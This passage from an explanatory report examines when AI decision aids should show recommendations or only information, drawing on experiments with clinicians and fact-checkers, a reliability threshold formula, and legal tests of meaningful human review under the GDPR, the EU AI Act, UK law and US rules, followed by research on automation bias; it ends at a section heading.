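Those experiments used cockpit aids, process-control simulations and other systems that mostly predate modern machine learning. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested two displays for clinicians who treat badly injured children. The study used 12 short cases based on real patients and recruited 35 clinicians from six hospital systems. In each case, a voice reported the injuries and examination findings for about 90 seconds. The clinician had to decide before a countdown ended whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery.

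Each clinician handled three cases without an aid. In another three, a display collected the findings and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added recommendations once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The analysis covered 816 decisions. Compared with no aid, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations and 1.26 times as high with information alone, though chance could easily explain the second difference. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other. The odds ratio between them was 1.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 2.14, so the true advantage of adding recommendations could be large or nonexistent.

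Clinicians had often made up their minds before a recommendation appeared. In 71 decisions, a clinician was still working on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared. The clinician changed a right answer to the wrong one in only two of these. In six, a clinician who had not yet answered chose the wrong answer, and in another 26, the clinician had already made the same mistake. Late advice had little chance to mislead anyone, which may be why the experiment found no sign that wrong recommendations did harm.

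Clinicians' early answers also suggest that the recommendations don't explain all of the difference in accuracy. Answers that clinicians settled on while the voice was still speaking were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone, even though the two displays worked identically up to that point. Recommendations could have affected this gap only by prompting clinicians to revise early mistakes, which they rarely did.

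*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind that separated evidence from verdicts more clearly. The researchers built an assistant that searches the web, selects relevant quotations, explains what they imply and judges whether a sentence is accurate. They showed different parts of this output to separate groups of about 72 paid online participants. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

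| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures, as the value that makes the two parts average 69.8%. It means that participants who saw the assistant's wrong verdicts corrected about 45% of them. People who saw only the evidence got 64% of the same sentences right.

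When the assistant was wrong, its verdict significantly reduced people's accuracy if it came with reasoning or a confidence score, but not if it was shown alone. This suggests that hiding the explanation may matter as much as hiding the answer.

Evidence alone was the only version that significantly improved overall accuracy over no assistance, but its 3.5-point lead over the version with evidence, reasoning and verdict was not significant. In a later round, when participants had more practice, they got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output, which included a confidence score, lowered it to 70.0%.

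In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI verdict on a series of claims and asked whether they would use it or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and most often named these as the most useful information. They used the documents less when the system also supplied a written explanation. Since everybody saw the verdict, the experiment can't show what would happen without it. In early trial sessions, however, people who had unlimited time to judge the claims often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI's answer. The researchers then added a time limit and changed the question to make participants engage with the AI's answer.

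### How reliable a recommendation has to be

A recommendation helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong, so whether to show it depends partly on how often it is right. Call that share r. Compare a display that only informs with one that adds a recommendation. Let G be the accuracy that people gain from the recommendation when the system is right, and L the extra accuracy that they lose when it is wrong, both in percentage points. Over all cases, adding the recommendation changes accuracy by:

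**rG − (1 − r)L**

The recommendation is worth showing if this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for r gives the threshold, r*:

**threshold = L / (G + L)**

Suppose that a right recommendation raises accuracy by 5 points and a wrong one lowers it by 20. The system then has to be right at least four times for every time it is wrong, which puts the threshold at 20 / 25, or 80%. Recommending improves accuracy by 2.5 points if the system is right 90% of the time and reduces it by 2.5 points if the system is right 70% of the time.

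This treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose instead that an error caused by a wrong recommendation costs k times as much as an error that a right one prevents. L then counts k times over, and the threshold becomes kL / (G + kL):

| Cost of an added error compared with a prevented one | Reliability needed when G = 5 and L = 20 |
|---|---|
| The same | 80% |
| Twice as high | 88.9% |
| Five times as high | 95.2% |
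| Ten times as high | 97.6% |

The threshold rises when the errors that recommendations add are worse than the ones they prevent. This would happen if wrong recommendations led to wrongful refusals while right ones mostly prevented small overpayments. High stakes alone do not raise the threshold, because if every error becomes ten times as harmful, the good and the harm that recommendations do both grow tenfold.

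The benefits agency's system is right on 9,500 of 10,000 claims. With the same G and L, its recommendations would prevent 475 errors on those claims and add 100 on the other 500. That is a clear improvement if the agency counts all errors equally. But if each added error does five times as much harm as a prevented one would have, the 100 added errors count as 500, and the agency would do slightly better to show only the facts.

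The fact-checking experiment gives a rough estimate of how accurate a real system must be before adding its verdict and reasoning to the evidence helps people overall. Adding them raised people's accuracy by 6.7 points when the assistant was right (86% against 79.3% with evidence alone) and lowered it by about 19 points when the assistant was wrong (45% against 64%). The threshold is therefore about 74%, well above the assistant's accuracy of 60.5%. This estimate is shaky because it rests on small differences between groups. If the true gain were 3 points, the threshold would be about 86%.

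The assistant was right on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences, most of which were easier. That is above 74%, so people would do better with the verdict if G and L were the same there. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller kinds of assistance beat evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident, but varying the display by sentence did not improve overall results.

The relevant measure of reliability is how often the system is right on the cases that people review. An agency might let its software settle simple claims and send only the doubtful ones to caseworkers. Software that is right on 95% of all claims might then be right on only 60% of those that reach a caseworker, where its recommendations could do more harm than good.

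G and L also depend on how people work. L was probably small among the trauma clinicians because most had formed their own view before the recommendation appeared. As L approaches zero, so does the threshold, and even a mediocre system can offer useful advice.

### Experts in realistic control rooms

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that designers of complex workplaces can rely on the degree-of-automation trade-off. In about twenty years of studying automation in realistic simulators, they found that such models rarely predicted what happened.

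Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students, and one of these gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Among these four, more automation improved routine performance in one experiment, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Only one, with air traffic controllers, also tested performance after the automation broke down, and it found that more automation had no effect.

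Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation did not affect routine performance or workload, but it improved the operators' awareness of the situation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning's critique substantially weakens the claim that the trade-off is a general law. But the nuclear results they report don't include performance after a failure, so they cover only part of the trade-off. One of the four experiments with non-students is also Sarter and Schroeder's, which put airline pilots in a full simulator. The best evidence that wrong commands do more harm than wrong status information therefore comes from the kind of setting Jamieson and Skraaning prefer, although it is a single experiment with 27 people.

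They also object to ranking systems by degree of automation. Several airlines adopted fixed levels and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot's functions in ways that don't form a single scale. The distinction between informing and recommending doesn't need such a scale, because the designer only has to decide whether to show a proposed answer.

The student experiments may apply better to a benefits office than to a nuclear plant's control room, because a caseworker's job is in some ways closer to the laboratory tasks. The claim doesn't change while she reads it, and she usually deals with one system at a time. However, none of these researchers tested whether the results transfer better to her work.

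### Information can mislead too

Someone has to choose what a display shows, and that choice can push people towards an answer even if the display never states one. One surgical resident in the trauma experiment worried that the summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information".

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured this kind of influence in a shopping experiment. They showed 278 people product descriptions, AI summaries of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, and asked for an opinion after each. For some products they reversed the tone of Amazon's own summary, so that a camera with fast autofocus was described as having slow autofocus.

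Participants' opinions moved toward the summary they read, even though none of the summaries told them what to buy. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones, and summaries had more influence on people who read them before the reviews. Participants nevertheless rated the reviews as more helpful, so they may not have noticed how much the summary had affected them. Choosing a dog leash for a friend is very different from deciding on a transfusion, and a trained clinician may be harder to sway.

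Showing everything is not a good solution. Jain and colleagues also gave one group the assistant's raw search results without the selected quotations. This group was no more accurate than people with no help, and it took the longest over each sentence. Selecting quotations apparently made the evidence useful.

How well an informing system protects people depends on whether the error is in the information it shows or only in the verdict drawn from that information. Sarter and Schroeder's status display could be wrong about the ice itself, and when it was, pilots who relied on it did worse than pilots with no aid. Jain and colleagues sorted their cases by whether the final verdict was wrong, but they acknowledge that the quotations behind a wrong verdict may have been accurate and useful, so people who never saw the verdict could still reason their way to the right answer.

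The same goes for a benefits claim. If the system extracts the right income but applies the wrong eligibility rule, removing its recommendation gives the caseworker a good chance of reaching the correct decision. If it misreads monthly wages of $900 as $1,900, she may refuse the claim even without a recommendation. To catch that mistake, she needs the payslip next to the figure and a reason to compare them.

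### The accuracy and time given up

An agency that hides its system's recommendations loses their benefit when the system is right. In the fact-checking experiment, that benefit was almost 7 points. If recommendations raise reviewers' accuracy by 5 points when the system is right and lower it by 20 points when it is wrong, the benefits agency would avoid 100 errors by hiding them but make 475 others.

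Showing reviewers only the facts gives up more benefit as systems improve. The assistant that Jain and colleagues tested was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that current ones far surpass, and a newer assistant would probably be right more often. Its remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Suppose that a system is right 99% of the time, and that its recommendations raise reviewers' accuracy by 2 percentage points when it is right and lower it by 60 when it is wrong. Recommendations then reduce the total number of errors as long as the system is right more than about 97% of the time, which this one is. If each added error is five times as harmful as a prevented one, the threshold rises to 99.3% and the agency should show only the facts. Greater reliability therefore weakens the case for showing only the facts, but that case can still hold where some errors are much worse than others.

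Reading evidence also takes time. In the fact-checking experiment, every kind of assistance slowed people down, and displays of evidence were among the slowest. An extra minute per claim would add about 167 hours to the agency's work over 10,000 claims. Neither display slowed the trauma clinicians, but they were working under time pressure.

Some users want a clear answer. When Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed emergency doctors about early designs, some found risk levels hard to interpret, and one asked whether "medium risk" meant the system recommended the treatment. A risk score is formally information, but a caseworker who sees "high risk of fraud" beside a claim may take it as advice to refuse. A rule that treats informing and recommending differently therefore needs to specify whether such a score counts as information or as a recommendation.

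## Where the law draws the line between informing and deciding

An organisation that lets a system decide alone usually has more legal duties to the people affected than one that only gives its staff information. Courts and regulators therefore often have to decide whether a label such as "high risk of fraud" only informs a caseworker or in effect decides the claim. The difference in duties also gives organisations a reason to describe their systems as aids and to place an employee near the end of the process.

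### "Solely" in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The law's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples.

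An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

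Article 22 therefore does not cover a decision if a person takes a real part in it before it is made. A person who hears a complaint afterwards is a safeguard, but the decision still counts as automated.

In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, even though the word "solely", read literally, would exempt any decision that an employee approved with a click. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the system's output without influencing the result, the authorities still regard the decision as solely automated.

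An organisation can fall short of this without meaning to deceive anyone. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes workplaces where a reviewer has to justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. In a busy office, this can mean that a tool meant to support decisions ends up making them. A reviewer with full authority to change a result may also have too little time to find a reason to. If the benefits agency expected her to clear 60 claims an hour, she would have one minute for a file in which checking income alone takes almost five.

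### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held on them and how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

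The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it had only done preparatory work, and the bank might escape because an employee had signed the letter. The applicant would also struggle to get an explanation, since a bank usually doesn't know how a bureau calculates its scores.

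A supplier's description of its product does not determine whether the law treats the output as a decision. A "high risk of fraud" label can count as one if caseworkers refuse nearly everyone given that label, even if the software never recommends a refusal.

The Court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", and it may be hard to tell from an organisation's records how much its staff rely on one. Suppose a lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may never look past the score, or they may examine each file and independently agree with it because the scores are good. DLA Piper makes the same point about overrides, which can be rare because a system performs well or because people rely on it too much. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at what staff do when the score is wrong.

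### The reviewers at Uber

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in a case about Uber, which had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist team investigated such cases and that two of them had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

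The appeal court found that two signatures were not enough for Uber to demonstrate meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that nobody had heard the drivers and that Uber had not shown its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

The ruling required Uber to prove that its review was real, which makes sense because drivers cannot see the process. It also treated a conversation with the driver as relevant evidence. Someone who reads only the file that triggered the alert may be unable to learn that an odd pattern of trips has an innocent explanation. The court examined the conditions in which people reviewed the alerts but did not require Uber to show how often they corrected the software.

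An EU directive adopted in 2024 goes further for platform workers. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without that protection, an employee might be formally allowed to overrule the software but expect trouble if she did it often. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

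### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several digital laws. The article would state that organisations may make solely automated decisions only in the three permitted cases, replacing the right not to be subject to such decisions. A company could also call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

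In *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi objects that the new wording turns a prohibition into a permission with conditions and risks making human intervention a formality. The first objection seems weaker than the second, because the Court of Justice already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, and a rule that permits something only in three cases forbids it in all others. The new wording might still encourage judges to interpret the exceptions broadly.

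The change to the contract exception would have more practical effect. At present, a company that calls automation necessary may have to explain why it could not use an equally effective human process. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed wording to the Uber case. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger position, because it could have argued that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection. This is a prediction about how judges would reason, from an institute with a clear interest in workers' rights, but it follows closely from the text. The directive on platform work should protect drivers from much of the effect, but people who apply for loans or insurance have no equivalent protection. Benefit claimants would notice little, because agencies usually automate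 under a specific law, not a contract.

In the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, the first draft of their position dropped the Commission's proposed change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. That draft was the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. A further draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated 21 May, included a revised Article 22. It restored the wording of a right, but its explanatory text still appears to let a company automate a decision that a human could also take.

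In June, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text, so Article 22 still applies in its original form.

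Another part of the package could matter just as much, because a right to meaningful human involvement is worth less to people who cannot find out what the human did. In a related case, six Uber drivers used their GDPR right of access to request data on how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse more of these requests, for example when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. Under the Council's May draft, the company would have to prove that a request was abusive.

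### Human oversight in the AI Act

An organisation can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a person real influence over the decision. Under the EU's AI Act, that does not exempt a high-risk system from Article 14, which applies whether the system recommends or decides. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses.

The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

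- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions especially for systems that provide information or recommendations
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the task. Some organisations, including public bodies, must also describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

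Article 14 names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a statute, but it only requires the developer to enable reviewers to remain aware of it. An on-screen warning and an hour of training might satisfy a lenient regulator, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to check whether reviewers who are aware of the bias correct more errors. A stricter regulator could argue that oversight that misses most errors is not "effective". No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

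Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive the second person for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most damage, if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

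How much the second person helps depends heavily on how "separately" the two reviewers work. Suppose each reviewer alone would reject 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve a false match 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so together they stop 51%. If the second reviewer follows the first, they still stop only 30%. Two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure is probably in between. A second check also blocks more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of them, two independent reviewers would reject about 4%.

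### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A developer can avoid Article 14 if its system falls outside the high-risk category. Under Article 6(3), a system used in a sensitive field such as welfare or recruitment is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

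| What the system does | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts incoming documents by type |
| Improves the result of a finished human activity | Tidies the language of a decision letter that a caseworker has written |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter | Points out that one caseworker refuses far more claims than colleagues do |
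| Performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Translates a foreign tenancy agreement |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A fraud score for individual claimants would therefore not qualify for the exemption, even if caseworkers treated it as one small piece of information.

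Software that reads wages from payslips exposes a weakness in this distinction. Its task looks purely preparatory, but a misread wage may determine whether a household receives any money. The words "materially influencing" could cover such a tool. But the developer makes the first assessment, and a developer who assumes that a caseworker will check the figure against the payslip is likely to conclude that the tool has little influence. That assumption then keeps the tool out of the category for which Article 14 requires someone to plan for the caseworker's oversight.

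These duties are not yet binding. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the Council approved a delay on 29 June (Pala, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for benefits or credit, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were late technical standards, late guidance and unprepared national authorities, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly postponed the rules and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Until the new dates, Article 22 remains the main general EU rule on whether a human has really taken part in a decision.

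### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. These provisions came into force in February 2026.

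The definition puts into statute what EU authorities had set out only in guidelines. But the consequences of failing the test are milder. A British organisation may now automate most significant decisions on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, except a new one that covers a short list of interests Parliament has recognised in advance. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, so a housing claim and a disability claim at the same agency could fall under different rules.

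This may make organisations more honest about automation. A lender that can lawfully automate decisions if it offers a proper appeal has less reason to pretend that an employee weighed each application. But more people will get a human review only if they ask for one, and some who receive a wrong decision won't ask.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, wrote its guidance on AI and data protection before the law changed. The guidance says reviewers' involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. They must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and they should weigh it against all the available data and any additional factors. The ICO has been revising the guidance to fit the new Act. Under the Act, ministers can also make regulations that specify which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement, and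 they could use this power either to rule out rubber-stamping or to approve a weak form of review.

### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device, which can spare the manufacturer a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge. It must support a health professional or give them recommendations. And it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

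In 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly. Software could offer a list of options, but software that gave a single specific answer generally counted as a device. The agency cited automation bias as one reason, since people are more likely to follow a single recommendation, particularly when they are short of time.

The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. Under the revised guidance, it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The change removes an incentive to add poor options to a list to avoid regulation. It also allows the kind of display that Sarter and Schroeder found most dangerous when it was wrong, although their participants were pilots who could not inspect the display's reasoning.

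Software for urgent decisions is still more likely to count as a device, because a doctor who has to act at once cannot realistically check how it reached its answer. The trauma display that Mastrianni and colleagues tested, which recommended transfusions against a countdown, would probably remain a device for this reason.

The fourth criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends and makes possible, so a product can satisfy it by showing its sources and logic clearly, whether or not any doctor opens them. In some designs, a feature that helps meet the criterion could even reduce how much people check, as written explanations did in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

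### A risk score in the courtroom

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Loomis scored high on all of its risk measures, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret.

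The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may not be the determining factor, and the judge must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how the software classifies minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

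Requiring separate reasons demands more than a signature, because the judge has to put her reasoning on the record, where a higher court can examine it. But she writes those reasons after seeing the score. A serious charge and a long criminal record will often support either a shorter or a longer sentence, so she can sincerely cite them even if the score led her to choose one over the other. The judge who sentenced Loomis said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which may be true but could not be tested.

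Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" the scores but may not "rely" on them. The EU Court of Justice made a similar distinction with the phrase "draws strongly". But the EU court could look at what happened to loan applicants in general, while the Wisconsin court had to work out what had influenced one judge in one case.

### Other American rules on human review

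The United States has no general federal law that gives people a right to human review of companies' automated decisions, though some rules cover particular fields or the government.

An April 2025 White House memorandum gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards, including human oversight, for "high-impact" AI. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a person oversees that decision. An agency therefore cannot avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer, though its chief AI officer can waive them for a particular use. The memorandum does not cover companies or state benefits offices.

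Before a private Medicare plan refuses care as not medically necessary, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the proposed refusal. The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in 2024 that an algorithm may assist with these decisions, but that insurers must base each one on the individual patient's circumstances.

California has a stricter law, in force since January 2025. Under Senate Bill 1120, an insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may still approve care by itself, so the law requires human review only where a mistake would deprive the patient of treatment. It sets no minimum time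 for that review. A doctor could have the patient's whole file open and decline the request seconds after the software suggested it, and a regulator would need usage logs or testimony to show that she had not considered the file.

Arizona's version, which took effect in mid-2026, is meant to address this. A medical director must individually review each denial, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Because the rule uses the word "solely", it has most of the difficulties that word has caused in Europe.

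California's privacy regulator has written one of the most precise definitions of human involvement. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, which covers significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. A business is exempt from that part only if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who knows what a score of 62 means but looks at nothing else would fail the second condition.

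### What each test requires of the person

| Test | Presence | Authority | Competence | Time | Proof of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as EU authorities and the Amsterdam court read it | Not enough alone | Required | Required | Implied by the duty to consider the data | The company must show that the review was real |
| SCHUFA judgment | Not enough alone | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on how strongly the user relies on the score |
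| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Required, and doubled for some biometric matches | Required | Required, with training | Implied by the duty to support overseers | None stated beyond "effective" oversight |
| UK Act and ICO guidance | Not enough alone | Required by the guidance | Required by the guidance | Implied by the duty to weigh the data | None stated |
| FDA criteria | A health professional | Assumed | Assumed | Enough to review the basis | None |
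| *State v. Loomis* | A judge | Inherent in the office | Written warnings only | Not specified | Reasons apart from the score |
| California law on insurers | A licensed professional | Required | Required in the clinical issues | Not specified | None |
| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Not enough alone | Required | Must understand the output | Not specified | None |

Authority and competence appear most often, perhaps because an organisation can document them easily with a job description and a training certificate. Time is harder to promise, since it costs money on every case. A manager at the benefits agency could cut the review time for each claim from five minutes to one without changing the reviewers' job descriptions.

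The Uber, SCHUFA and Loomis rulings come closest to examining what the human contributed, but none of the tests in the table requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of the software's errors or limits how often they override correct decisions. A well-trained reviewer who checks every file carefully and is free to overrule the software would satisfy nearly all of these tests, even if she added more errors than she corrected.

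## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

A caseworker with all the authority and training the law requires can still approve a refusal that the payslip in front of her contradicts. This is usually called automation bias, but the term doesn't explain why she did it. She may not have looked at the payslip, or she may have read it and trusted the software more. She may also have seen the mistake and decided that correcting it would be too much trouble. Researchers have designed experiments that separate some of these causes.

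### Missed problems and wrong instructions

People who work with an automated aid can make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the aid fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. For example, a caseworker might overlook an applicant's second job because the software did not mention it. In an error of commission, the aid gives a wrong instruction and the person follows it, either without checking or despite evidence against it. The caseworker might, for instance, approve a refusal that the software proposed after misreading a wage.

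*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both with a basic flight simulator. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, 80 students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid sometimes failed, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

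Out of 100 events, the aid said nothing about six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The figures for missed events are the clearer evidence, because both groups faced the same events with the same instruments, so only the aid can explain the difference. The wrong instructions allow no such comparison, since the group without the aid never received them. Still, almost a quarter of the participants who received the six wrong instructions followed all of them, and only one followed none.

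Over the whole session, participants with the aid did better than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. With gains and losses of that size, an aid improves overall performance if it is right on more than about 80% of events, and this one was right on 88%. The article's abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events the aid missed. The experiment shows that the aid created new errors, but not that people would have been better off without it.

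Participants underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer errors, while those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility tended to make more. These are correlations among 39 people who answered the questions after the trials, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

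### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traces both kinds of error largely to attention. Someone with several tasks can't watch everything, so she concentrates on whatever seems to need her. Each time the system gets something right, watching it seems a little less worthwhile. She checks less often, and because usually nothing bad happens, the habit grows stronger.

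In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered and managed fuel in a simulator while an automated system monitored the engine, and they had to catch the system's failures. They detected about 33% of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Participants could evidently see the failures, but they stopped watching closely when they had other work to do and no reason to worry about the system.

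Reviewers can accept a wrong output even after looking at the evidence against it. In simulations of industrial plants, some people who followed a wrong diagnosis had skipped the checks that would have exposed it. Others had called up every relevant reading but either discounted the contradiction or failed to take it in. A benefits agency could therefore have a record of a caseworker opening a payslip when she never took in the figure on it.

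Errors of omission and commission also seem to respond to different experiences. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced missed alarms, while others were only told that alarms could be missed. Those who had experienced the failures later watched the plant more closely and made fewer errors of omission, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the pattern makes sense because a missed alarm doesn't show people that the aid's diagnoses can also be wrong.

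People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even without an automated aid. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, the same laboratory found that people also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. This suggests that they had mainly become less willing to answer "yes", rather than less able to see the targets. A reviewer whose system seldom errs will probably shift in the same way, catching a smaller share of its errors and wrongly overriding fewer of its correct outputs.

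### When a better system lets more errors through

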